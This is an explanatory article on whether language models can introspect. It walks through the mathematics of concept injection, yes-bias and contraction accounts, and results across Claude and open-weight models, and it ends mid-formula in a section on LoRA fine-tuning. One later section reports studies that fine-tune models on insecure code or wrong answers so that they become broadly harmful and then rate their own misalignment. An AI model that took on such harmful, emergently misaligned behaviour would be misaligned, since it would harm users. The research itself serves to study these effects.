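# Mechanistic explanations of apparent introspection in language models

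## The concept injection experiment and the mathematics behind it

Introspection is the ability to observe and report one's own mental states. People do it easily, but philosophers and psychologists disagree about what it is. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), some connect it closely with consciousness and others regard it as an elaborate illusion. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, also produce statements about their own inner states, but these statements prove little by themselves. Developers train the models on enormous amounts of human writing, much of it by people describing what they think and feel, so a model can imitate those descriptions whether or not anything inside it corresponds to them.

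In 2025 researchers began to test whether language models can introspect by altering a model's internal state in a known way, asking the model whether it notices anything, and comparing its answer with the alteration. Some models sometimes answer correctly. In related work, researchers fine-tune a model (train it further on a narrow set of examples) to take risks, for example, and the model then describes itself as risk-seeking although nobody told it that it was. Whether either result counts as introspection depends on how the model produces the correct answer. Proposed explanations range from a general bias towards the word "yes" to a small circuit that responds to unusual activity, and researchers disagree about whether a model that works in such a way can still be said to introspect. To evaluate these explanations, readers need to know roughly what happens inside a language model between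 the question and the answer.

### How a transformer turns text into an answer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that might come next. Nearly all current models do this with an architecture called the transformer. At each token position a transformer keeps a long vector of numbers, the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper published in July 2026 by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. The stream starts out as a vector that encodes little more than the token itself. Each layer then computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it, so that after layer $\ell$ the stream at position $t$ is

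$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(0)} + \sum_{i=1}^{\ell}\left(a_t^{(i)} + m_t^{(i)}\right)$$

where $a$ is what the layer's attention heads contribute and $m$ is what its MLP contributes. The value of this vector at one position and one layer is an activation. Because layers only add, a vector that enters the stream at layer 40 is still a term in the sum at layer 60, unless some layer in between adds its opposite.

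Attention heads carry information from one token position to another. A head computes a query $q_t = W_Q h_t$ at the position that is looking and a key $k_s = W_K h_s$ at every position it could look at, up to and including its own. The match between query and key sets how much weight each position gets:

$$A_{ts} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{ts}\, W_O W_V h_s$$

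Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors, and the softmax function turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The queries and keys therefore determine how much weight a head gives each token position, while the value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$ determine what it copies from those positions.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It computes $m = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b)$, where $\sigma$ is a function with a bend in it, in the simplest case $\sigma(x)=\max(0,x)$. Each row of $W_{\text{in}}$ defines a neuron, which measures how far the activation points in a particular direction. The neuron outputs nothing below a threshold, and above it adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the excess. If the layer were purely linear, its response to the sum of two vectors would be the sum of its responses to each.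 The bend means it can respond to a combination, or to a departure from what is usual, in a way that neither part would produce alone.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream $h$ by an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$, which has one row $u_i$ for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a logit, $z_i = u_i \cdot h$, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. (The formulas here omit the rescaling that transformers apply to the vector before each of these steps.) A program draws one token from the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. For a yes-or-no question, the relevant quantity is the yes–no logit difference $(u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}})\cdot h$, which is positive when "yes" is more probable than "no".

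The logit lens, one of two main tools for studying a model's middle layers, multiplies a middle layer's activation by $W_U$ as if it came from the final layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. It works well in late layers but degrades in earlier ones, where the model does not yet represent information in the coordinates of the output. *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) applied the logit lens to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and found clear signs of an injected concept in the residual stream, even though the model's written answers denied any injection. These signs were weaker in the final layers.

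Activation patching replaces only selected activations in one run of the model with those from another run. If the answer changes, the selected activations causally affect it, which the logit lens cannot establish.

### Making a concept vector and adding it

If activations are vectors and layers pass on information by adding to them, an experimenter can add a vector too. Researchers call this activation steering, and they used it to push a model towards a topic or manner of speaking before anyone used it to study introspection. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, turned it into a test of self-report and posted a first version of the work online in October 2025.

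Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, made most of the vectors from a single template. For a concept $c$, the model receives the request "Tell me about $c$", and the experimenter records its activation at a chosen layer on the last token before the answer begins. The same request with 100 other words (desks, gondolas, vinegar, patience and so on) gives a baseline, and the steering vector is the difference:

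$$v_c = h(c) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{b} h(b)$$

Subtracting the mean removes what all the prompts have in common, such as being a request for information that is about to be answered. What remains is roughly what sets $c$ apart. Since the recording is made when the model is about to talk about $c$, the vector plausibly also carries some disposition to do so. Injection is then a single addition, $h' = h + \alpha v_c$, where $\alpha$ is the strength, and the altered vector feeds into every later layer.

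A made-up model with three numbers per activation shows the arithmetic. Suppose "desks", "vinegar" and "patience" give $(1,0,3)$, $(2,1,4)$ and $(0,2,2)$, with mean $(1,1,3)$, and "bread" gives $(4,0,3)$. The vector for bread is then $(3,-1,0)$. The third coordinate, which all four prompts share to a similar degree, has cancelled. Now let the model read a question about injected thoughts, with activation $h=(0,2,1)$, and let the output step read "bread" off the first coordinate, $u_{\text{bread}}=(1,0,0)$, and "yes" and "no" off the third, $u_{\text{yes}}=(0,0,1)$ and $u_{\text{no}}=(0,0,3)$. If no further layer intervenes, this happens:

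| Strength α | Activation h′ | Logit of "bread" | Logit of "yes" | Logit of "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 2, 1) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 1.5, 1) | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | (6, 0, 1) | 6 | 1 | 3 |

The model still answers "no" at low strength and outputs "bread" at high strength. It never answers "yes", because the yes–no logit difference stays at −2 throughout. A real concept vector might happen to favour "yes", which would produce affirmative answers even if the model detected nothing, so experimenters have to check for this bias.

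### What Lindsey did and found

In the prompt, a user claims to be an interpretability researcher with access to the model's internals. The user explains that patterns of neural activity correspond to concepts, that these patterns ("thoughts") can be injected, and that half of the trials will contain a thought about a specific word while the other half are controls. The user then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts at the blank line before this question and continues over every token of the answer.

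Lindsey ran the test on nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, and varied the layer and the injection strength (1, 2, 4 or 8), with 50 trials for each combination. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. A successful answer had to be coherent, claim a detection, and then name the right concept. An answer that mentioned the word before claiming to have noticed it counted as a failure.

By these rules, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. Opus 4 did about as well, and the other models did worse. The production models gave no false positives in 100 control trials without an injection. With 50 trials, a 20% success rate has a standard error of nearly six percentage points, and selecting the best combination of strength and layer biases the rate slightly upward. Zero false positives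 in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Even so, noise can't plausibly explain the difference between the two rates. A model that guessed "yes" at random would also have done so on control trials, and on injection trials it would still have had to name the right word out of thousands.

In failed trials, a weak injection usually produced a plain denial. Sometimes the concept appeared in the denial itself. With "ocean" injected, Opus 4.1 said it detected nothing and added that the ocean remained calm. With strong injections, the concept took over the answer. The vector for "dust" led the model to describe a speck of dust as though it were there, and still stronger injections produced garbled text. When the injection came at a late layer, the model sometimes denied it, used the word by accident and then corrected itself. The toy model above reproduces the denials and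 the way the concept intrudes on answers, but nothing in it corresponds to the 20% of trials that succeeded.

To test whether the vectors made the model more likely to say "yes" to any question, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no. Ten were factual (whether Australia is larger than Asia, whether most spiders have six legs) and ten were about the model (whether it gets tired, whether it can make phone calls). The model did not answer "yes" more often. This rules out a bias strong enough to change answers the model gives with high confidence, but not a weaker one.

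Another possible explanation was that the injected concept makes the model more likely to mention the word, and that claiming a detection is the easiest way to do so. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt to ask the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could mention the word without claiming a detection. The success rate hardly changed, at 18% of 50 trials, which makes the simple form of this explanation hard to defend.

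Results also varied with the concept, the model and the prompt. Abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" worked best. Injecting random vectors, scaled to the size of a concept vector at strength 8, led to claims of detection in 9 of 100 trials. Base models, which are trained only to predict text and not to act as assistants, gave many false positives and showed no net ability to detect injections. Some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals also claimed detections on trials with no injection, so the production models avoid such errors partly because of how their developers trained them to answer. When the prompt asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the setup, injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers reflected the injected concept in a way that suggested awareness of it. Lindsey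 interprets this to mean that the explanation in the original prompt primes the ability. The rise in affirmative answers would also fit a mild bias towards answering "yes".

### Four criteria for introspective awareness

The grading is strict because Lindsey defines introspective awareness by four conditions that a model's description of its own internal state must meet.

*Accuracy* requires that the description be true. Models often fail even this test, for instance when they claim knowledge they lack or misdescribe how they worked out a sum.

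*Grounding* requires that a description depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model may correctly say that it is a transformer, but it gives that answer because its training data contained it, and would still give it if its architecture changed. Concept injection tests grounding directly, because the experimenter changes the state and checks whether the description changes too.

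*Internality* requires that the influence run inside the network and not through the text the model has already produced. A model steered to write repeatedly about bread could infer from its own output that something was wrong, as could any other reader. A trial therefore counts as a success only if the model reports the detection before the injected concept's name appears in its output.

The most demanding criterion is *metacognitive representation*, which requires the report to derive from an internal representation of the state as a state, something like "a thought about love" rather than just "love". Lindsey gives the example of a model whose neurons an experimenter stimulates so that it tends to say "love". Asked what it is thinking about, the model begins with the usual "I am thinking about", and the bias then supplies the last word. The sentence is true, depends on the state, and did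 not come from reading earlier output, but nothing in the model registered the state before the sentence ended. The yes-or-no question is meant to block this route, because a bias toward saying "love" does not by itself make "yes" more likely. Lindsey acknowledges that this evidence is indirect and that the paper does not identify any metacognitive representation.

The definition says nothing about mechanism beyond these constraints. A rather shallow circuit could satisfy all four.

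### Related experiments and newer models

The paper contains three further experiments. In the first, Lindsey injected a concept over the tokens of an unrelated sentence, and the models could both name a word they were "thinking" about and copy the sentence correctly, at rates well above chance. In the second, Lindsey inserted a word such as "bread" into the model's response. The model normally described the word as an accident, but tended to accept it as intended if the matching concept had been present in its activations beforehand. In the third, models represented aquariums more strongly when told to think about them while writing something else than when told not to. The experiment with the inserted word worked best at a layer slightly past the middle of Opus 4.1, rather than two-thirds of the way through, which suggests that these abilities do not all depend on the same mechanism.

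Lindsey finished testing before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has since run a variant of the test on that model, described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The paper introduces the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. For each word, it finds the direction in activation space that on average makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. The researchers injected such directions while the model was reading the user's question, and the model named the injected concept in most trials. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, the researchers injected "lightning" and the model reported that the injected thought was about lightning.

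The majority cannot be compared directly with the 20%, because the two numbers measure different things. In the 2026 setup, the researchers appear to have written the claim of detection into the model's answer in advance, so the model only had to fill in the concept, which tests identification rather than detection. The researchers also selected the injected directions for their power to make the model produce a word.

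The experiment does indicate that correct identification comes mainly from these word-linked directions. The researchers made concept vectors by Lindsey's method and split each into a part composed of a few such directions and a remainder. The word-linked part held only 6–7% of the vector's variance, yet injecting it alone produced correct names nearly as often as injecting the pure directions did. Injecting the remainder produced few correct names, even at several times the strength.

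Outsiders cannot measure how well the newest Claude models detect injections, because the experiment requires access to a model's activations. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reran existing versions of the experiment on a wide range of models and called the first year's results "fairly messy". Shiller also noted that only the leading companies can directly examine the most plausible candidates. Most of the work on mechanisms therefore uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

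### Naming and noticing

Naming the concept is the less remarkable of the two things a successful answer does. Once the model has said yes and started to explain what the thought is about, some concept word has to come next, and the injection has raised the logits of only one family of words. Steering had this effect long before anyone connected it with introspection, and Lindsey does not find it surprising.

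The "yes" is harder to explain. A vector for bread contains information about bread, but nothing in the way Lindsey made it connects it to injections, experiments or tampering. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports an argument that detection is the strongest existing test against causal bypassing, because the concept vector has no direct connection to the idea of having been injected. Causal bypassing occurs when an intervention makes a self-report true by a route that does not pass through the state reported.

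So some later part of the model has to compute "yes" from an activation that does not contain it. A single neuron for the concept would not be enough. In the toy model, a neuron that outputs $\max(0, h_1 - 4)$, with $h_1$ the first coordinate, gives 0 for the untouched activation and 2 for the one with bread injected at strength 2, and it could write that value into the stream to favour "yes". But it would do the same whenever a user asked for a recipe, and the production models do not report injected thoughts in ordinary conversation. The computation has to depend on whether the concept fits its context, and what counts as fitting changes with every prompt. Lindsey guesses that the models use some form of anomaly detection, but the paper does not test this. The mechanism cannot have developed to detect injected concepts, since there were none in training.

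## The view that injection merely shifts the answer towards yes

One explanation is that the model answers "yes" without any computation that detects the injection. An injected vector is largely unrelated to the surrounding text, so it disturbs whatever the later layers compute, including the scores of "yes" and "no". If the disturbance favours "yes", the model will claim to detect an injected thought for the same reason that it would agree, if asked, that the Earth is flat. The claim is true only because "yes" is the right answer to the experimenter's question on injected trials.

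Lindsey foresaw two forms of this objection. Concept vectors might bias the model towards answering yes, or they might make it less confident in the answer it would otherwise have given. Some algebra shows how these differ and what evidence would count against both.

### A constant push and a contraction

Let $L(q)$ be the yes–no logit difference for a question $q$. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, softmax turns it into a probability:

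$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}$$

The two answers are equally likely when $L=0$. $L_0$ is the value of $L$ without injection, $L_1$ is the value with it, and $\Delta L = L_1 - L_0$ is the change.

A *constant push* adds the same amount to the log-odds of "yes" against "no" on every question, so that $L_1 = L_0 + c$. The simplest case is when the injected vector reaches the output step unaltered. Logits are linear in the activation there, so $c = \alpha\,(u_{\text{yes}}-u_{\text{no}})\cdot v_c$, which does not depend on the activation that carries the question. Two theoretical papers describe steering in the same form. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses a simplified language model in which steering multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor that depends on the token and the strength, so the odds of "yes" against "no" change by a fixed ratio. *Belief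 Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats steering as a constant shift in log-odds, so the probability of the steered behaviour follows an S-shaped curve as the strength rises. The same push therefore changes the probability of "yes" much more for a question near the middle of the curve than for one at its flat bottom.

A *contraction* shrinks every difference by the same factor, so that $L_1 = \kappa L_0$ with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. Confident answers become less confident, whether they are yes or no. The rescaling that transformers apply before the output step could cause this, because it divides the activation by roughly its own length. Suppose the added vector is perpendicular to the activation, favours neither answer, and is $r$ times as long as the activation. Adding it lengthens the activation without changing the difference between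 the scores, so the rescaling reduces $L$ to $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$ of its former value. A fall to 30% would take a vector about 3.2 times as long as the activation. A much shorter vector might cause the same fall if it damaged the computations between the injection and the output step.

The two can also occur together, in which case

$$\Delta L(q) = c - (1-\kappa)\,L_0(q)$$

Now compare the detection question with a factual question whose answer is no, and call the difference between their shifts the detection advantage $D$:

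$$D = \Delta L(\text{detection}) - \Delta L(\text{factual}) = (1-\kappa)\,\bigl(L_0(\text{factual}) - L_0(\text{detection})\bigr)$$

The push cancels out of $D$, so a push alone gives $D=0$. With contraction, the sign of $D$ depends only on which question started further below zero. If the detection question starts nearer to zero than the factual one and $D$ is still positive, no mixture of push and contraction can fully explain the result.

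Suppose that without injection $L$ is −3 for the detection question and −10 for "Is the Earth flat?".

| | Detection question: L, P(yes) | "Is the Earth flat?": L, P(yes) |
|---|---|---|
| No injection | −3, 4.7% | −10, 0.005% |
| Constant push of +4 | +1, 73% | −6, 0.25% |
| Contraction to 30% | −0.9, 29% | −3, 4.7% |

The push moves both questions by exactly 4 logits, but afterwards the model claims a detection in nearly three trials out of four and calls the Earth flat in only about one in 400. An experimenter who only counts answers would wrongly conclude that the injection affects only the detection question. The contraction moves the flat-Earth question by 7 logits and the detection question by only 2.1. It can never move $L$ past zero, so it never makes "yes" the more likely answer, and a model that always outputs its highest-scoring token would keep answering "no" to both questions.

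Lindsey's control with unrelated questions counted "yes" answers and did not measure logits. If Opus 4.1's answers follow its probabilities, going from at most 3% false positives to 20% successes raises $L$ from −3.5 or lower to about −1.4 or higher, a shift of at least two logits. On a control question with a baseline of −10, a two-logit shift would produce roughly one "yes" per 3,000 answers. A shift large enough to produce the headline result could therefore have gone undetected in the control.

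### Godet's test on Mistral 22B

In *Introspection or confusion?*, Victor Godet made the comparison in logits. Godet told Mistral-Small-Instruct, an open model with 22 billion parameters, that it was in a test of its sensitivity to its own activations, and asked for a one-word answer to "Do you detect an injected thought?" The steering vector was the difference between a greeting in capital letters and the same greeting in ordinary type, and Godet added it only at the last token. The control question was whether the model believed that 1+1=3.

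As the strength increased, $L$ rose along similar curves for both questions, and a sweep over layers also gave matching patterns. At a steering scale of about 6, the model answered yes to the question about the injected thought and no to the question about the sum. This result would qualify as a sign of introspection under a control based on counting, but in Godet's plots it appears only where one of two similar curves has crossed zero and the other has not. Smaller Qwen and Llama models, some with a billion parameters or fewer, behaved the same way, and random vectors had a similar effect.

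Godet attributes the rise to confusion. $L$ averages about zero over arbitrary perturbations, so perturbing a model that starts far below zero will tend to bring $L$ closer to zero. This contraction account doesn't quite fit Godet's own results, because Mistral's top answer became "yes" at high strength. Individual perturbations may scatter $L$ around zero and sometimes leave it above zero, but a steady rise past zero also requires a further effect that favours "yes".

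In replies under the post, Mikolaj Hasik gave counter-examples from repeating the test, mostly on Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters, using concept vectors made by Lindsey's method. Some plots looked like Godet's, but in others the two questions responded differently. With "logic" injected into the larger model at scale 2, for example, the detection question moved to "yes" while the control stayed below its value without injection. Random vectors of the same length had weaker effects than concept vectors. Injecting "confusion" raised the yes–no difference for both questions, while "bomb" lowered the difference, possibly because of safety training. Hasik found no consistent mechanistic difference between the clear and unclear cases. Because these are selected plots without an overall count, they show that exceptions exist but not how common they are.

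### Fourteen open models

Agastya Sridharan's *Introspection or entropy?* reports a much broader experiment. Sridharan built vectors for 50 nouns and injected them at seven depths and five strengths into 14 open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. The prompt gave Lindsey's explanation of the experiment, then asked either whether the model had detected an injected thought or a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat. The model had to answer YES or NO, and Sridharan read the logits for those two answers at the first token of the response, so no second model was needed to grade the answers.

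The mean detection advantage was +0.013 logits, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.138 to +0.163. Individual models scored far from this average, with Qwen-1.7B at +4.14, Llama-3B at +3.27, OLMo-7B at −2.79 and Qwen-32B at −2.83. With four of the 14 scores that far from zero, an interval that counted each model as one observation would extend at least one logit to either side. The published interval is much narrower, presumably because it counts every pairing of a model with a concept as an observation. It supports the claim that these 14 models averaged about zero, but it is a poor guide to how another model would score.

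Contraction explains at least one of the negative scores, which seem at first to mean that injection makes a model less willing to report an injection. In Qwen-32B, the detection question started at −2.4 and moved up by 0.72, while the factual questions started at −8.9 and moved up by 3.55. The differences shrank to nearly the same proportion of their baselines, 70% and 60%, and the factual questions moved further because they started further from zero. Sridharan found that, across questions generally, the more firmly a model said no without injection, the more injection moved it towards yes.

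An inverted version of the test can distinguish a push towards "yes" from a contraction. Sridharan replaced the factual questions with ones whose correct answer is "yes", such as "Is the Earth round?", and the detection question with "Was this a control trial (no injection)?" A push towards "yes" should strengthen the correct answer about the Earth, whereas a contraction should weaken it. A model that detects injections should move towards "no" on the control-trial question, and by more than it does on the factual ones.

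The results were mixed. In Qwen-8B, Gemma-27B and Qwen-235B, answers to the factual questions moved towards "no", as contraction requires. Qwen-235B also moved towards "no" on the control-trial question, which would look like introspection without the factual result. Gemma-1B moved towards "yes" on every question. Qwen-14B became more inclined to say that an injected trial was a control. Mistral-123B behaved as a model that detects injection should, moving towards "no" on the control-trial question and towards "yes" on the factual questions. Sridharan isn't sure why, but suspects that contraction combines with the way each model understands the unusual wording. When Sridharan pooled all the questions and plotted each one's shift against its baseline, most of the irregularity disappeared, and large differences of either sign moved towards zero.

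The third experiment tested whether models could read the injected concept. Sridharan told each model that it might have received a thought about a particular word, such as "oceans", and asked whether it detected that thought. The injected vector was either the one for oceans or the one for one of the five concepts whose vectors were least similar, such as masquerades. A model that could read the concept should have leaned towards "yes" more strongly when word and vector matched. None of the 14 models did so to a statistically significant degree.

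Sridharan concludes that these models fail two of Lindsey's criteria, internality and metacognitive representation. The mismatch result doesn't support the conclusion about internality, because at the first token of the answer the model hasn't yet written anything from which it could infer an injection. The result is evidence against a metacognitive representation of *which* concept is present, but a model that detected only that something had happened to it would answer similarly in both conditions. The prompt may also have hidden a real effect, because an ocean vector is less out of place in a question about oceans than a masquerade vector is.

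Sridharan's post attributes the model's correct naming of the injected concept to "concept leakage", the ordinary effect of steering on word choice. On this account, the injection disturbs the model's scores, which leads it to say "Yes, I detect an injected thought". The vector is still active at every new token, so it then steers the model towards naming the concept. Neither step requires the model to represent its internal state as such.

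The blogger vgel, whose *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* had reached the opposite conclusion from experiments on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, replied to this part of the argument. After checking Sridharan's code, vgel objected that it keeps steering the model while it answers, which adds noise to the logits and makes it impossible to tell identification from leakage. In vgel's experiments, the injection ends before the question begins. Sridharan addressed the apparent conflict by arguing that the post covers many more models and concepts than vgel's, that it measures logits where vgel reports probabilities, and that baseline confidence accounts for most of the shifts.

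Sridharan also notes that the evidence for contraction consists of two output logits, and does not establish whether injection flattens the whole distribution over next tokens, whether the same thing happens in multiple-choice questions, or what inside the model would cause it. Sridharan claims that this test of introspection is badly confounded, but does not claim that open models are incapable of introspection.

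### Equal shifts in Llama 8B

The closest match between detection and control questions comes from *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026). They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it had detected an injected thought at a certain sentence and, under identical injections, asked factual control questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Over 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts in $L$ for the two kinds of question correlated at $r=0.999$. Correlation alone doesn't show that the shifts were equal in size, but their mean difference was only −0.006 logits, with a spread of 0.033, so injection did not shift the detection answer towards yes any more than it shifted the control answers.

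The points lie on the diagonal, where both shifts are equal, which favours a push over a contraction. Under contraction, each shift is proportional to its baseline, so the points would fall on the diagonal only if both kinds of question had the same baseline. The push was not always towards "yes". *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports a detection baseline of −3.96 and average shifts that are positive only for injections at layers 0 and 4. From layer 8 onwards, both questions moved slightly towards "no", and so away from zero.

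An appendix to the 2026 paper reports the same correlation and mean for a different control question, whether 1+1=3, and for different layers and strengths. It concludes that the "yes" answers reflect genuine sensitivity to the injection. Equal shifts can't show that, and the main text's reading is sound.

Injection pushes small models towards "yes" in general, which makes their answers to the yes-or-no question uninformative, so Hahami and colleagues used a task where this push cannot help. The model reads ten numbered sentences, one of which has a vector injected over its tokens, and has to give that sentence's number. They then trained models on this task with LoRA, injecting at random layers and rewarding the correct number. In the second task in the table, which they left out of the training, the model has to say which of two sentences received the stronger injection.

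| Model | Finding the sentence (chance 10%), before → after | Stronger of two (chance 50%), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 9.6% → 60.6% | 30.2% → 47.8% |
| Llama-3B | 14.4% → 34.7% | 41.6% → 42.5% |
| Llama-8B | 16.8% → 28.3% | 44.1% → 48.1% |

The gains on the trained task were large, especially for the smallest model, which began at chance. They depended on training with concept vectors and on varying the layer. Llama-1B reached only 14.9% after training on random noise, and training at a single fixed layer gave 28.2%. Training reduced general ability only slightly, with Llama-1B falling from 49.1% to 46.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

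Hahami and colleagues also report that the skill carried over to the second task, but the averages only weakly support this. Every average in the table remains below chance, and the best for Llama-1B, from a variant that also trained the model to name the concept, was 52.2%. These figures average over every layer and strength, including settings where no model does well. At its best setting, the trained Llama-1B scored 100% on both tasks, compared with 15.4% and 49.9% before training. The two larger models already reached 100% at their best settings without training. Some Llama-8B scores also differ between the main text and the appendix. For example, its score for finding the sentence after training on noise is 16.8% in one and 10.0% in the other.

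None of this changes the finding about "yes", because in every training example the phrase "Yes, I detect an injected thought" was already filled in and the model only had to supply the number. The training shows that a small model can learn to use a disturbance in its activations to answer correctly. Hahami and colleagues do not report whether the trained model would say yes more readily to the detection question than to a question about breathing underwater.

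### Where the two questions come apart

Converting vgel's probabilities into logits addresses Sridharan's complaint about them. With "cat" injected and a long explanation of how transformers might introspect in the prompt, the probability of "yes" to the detection question rose from 0.757% to 53.1%. That takes $L$ from −4.9 to +0.1, a shift of 5.0. For factual questions under the same conditions, "yes" rose from 0.001% to 0.005%, a shift of about 1.6 from a baseline near −11.5. Rounding makes the 1.6 uncertain, but the true shift can't be much above 2.4. With "bread" injected, the shifts were 3.5 for the detection question and about 1.1 for the factual questions.

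The detection question therefore moved further even though it started nearer to zero, which no combination of push and contraction can produce. The evidence covers only one model and two concepts. The effect also depended on the explanation. Without it, injecting "cat" moved the detection question by only 1.2 logits, no more than it moved the factual questions in the longer prompt.

Kulveit's team tested the same model with nine concepts and added control questions that are much more sensitive to a push towards "yes". These questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, have no agreed answer, and the model says yes to them about half the time. At $L=0$, a push of 4 logits would raise "yes" from 50% to 98%. The largest average rise on these questions was 8 percentage points, equivalent to about a third of a logit, although rises on some questions and falls on others could have partly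 cancelled out. The rate of "yes" answers to the detection question rose by as much as 39 points. For questions that often mislead the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the rate rose by up to 26 points, and in several conditions it rose by more than for the detection question, so injection does interact with uncertainty to some extent.

The team also replaced each concept vector with random noise of equal length. Averaged over 16 prompts, noise raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 percentage points and concept vectors raised it by 21.1. This counts against the idea that any disturbance would shift the answer towards "yes", but *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that vectors of equal length need not be equally disruptive, which leaves a gap in controls of this type. A concept vector lies along directions that later layers use, so it may disrupt their computation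 far more than noise of the same length.

In much larger models, injection can favour "no" on factual questions, the opposite of what the simple view predicts. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B and used the logit lens to track the ratio of "yes" to "no" through the layers. On factual questions whose answer is no, injection left the ratio at or below its normal value at most layers. On the detection question, it raised the ratio in the middle layers, often by a factor of 10 to 1,000, even on trials where the model then denied any injection.

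Their other controls suggest a narrower bias. They kept the form of the original prompt but changed the question so that "yes" was plainly false or the model had no evidence for it. At many layers, Qwen under injection said that a different model had received a thought as often as it said so of itself, and Lederman and Mahowald accept that the reports at those layers reflect a bias tied to the prompt. At one of the better settings, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it could feel hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Without injection, it always rejected the claim about the cow.

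Both rates are below those for the real question, which averaged 54% at that layer, and Lederman and Mahowald take the gap as evidence of introspection. But they compare rates, and in logits 54% and 29% are only about one unit apart. A model may well start out one logit more doubtful about having hands than about having an injected thought. The 54% rate is hard for pure contraction to explain, though, because contraction cannot raise the probability of "yes" above one half.

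Tasks that offer no "yes" answer raise a different problem for this view, because a shift common to all questions cannot select the correct position. Hahami and colleagues used one such task, with ten numbered sentences, which they took from a later experiment of Godet's. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) built another, in which the model must choose between ten positions and "none". Injecting random directions of equal size left the model's accuracy below chance.

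Some models, such as Qwen-1.7B, depart from Sridharan's average. Since $1-\kappa$ is at most one, contraction could produce Qwen-1.7B's score of +4.14 only if the detection question started at least 4.14 logits further below zero than the factual questions. Qwen-1.7B is also among the models in which Sridharan found only a weak correlation between the two shifts, so a disturbance common to both questions explains less in these models than in the others. Testing the push and the contraction on Opus 4.1 would require the logit differences behind its answers to the unrelated questions, with and without injection.

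## The view that self-descriptions after fine-tuning come from one added vector

Models also report on themselves correctly in experiments where nobody alters their activations. In *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a narrow habit without describing the habit to them. In separate experiments, models learned to choose a gamble over a sure reward, to write code with security flaws, or to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model must get the other player to say a secret word without using the word itself. The models could then describe these habits when asked about themselves.

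Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated all three settings on open models with 9 to 32 billion parameters. They asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" After LoRA training in every layer, the share of answers that showed awareness of the trained habit was 100% for the gambling models, 82% for insecure code, and 72% and 68% for the secret words "ring" and "spring".

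Self-descriptions can also change back after retraining. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, both of which tend to make a model harmful in general. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they scored how harmful the models' answers were and asked the models to rate themselves, using scales from 0 to 1 for both.

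| Average over model sizes | Harmfulness | Self-rated misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong trivia, then correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across 15 models, self-rated misalignment and harmful behaviour had a rank correlation of 0.79. But models retrained on correct trivia were about as harmful as models trained on insecure code, and rated themselves less than half as misaligned. Most of this gap comes from the two smaller models, whose self-ratings fell while much of the harmful behaviour remained. An explanation of these self-ratings has to account for both the usual agreement and the exceptions.

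### How a change to the weights can act as a constant

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, proposed a very simple one. LoRA leaves a layer's weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that for an input $x$ the layer computes

$$h = Wx + s\,BAx$$

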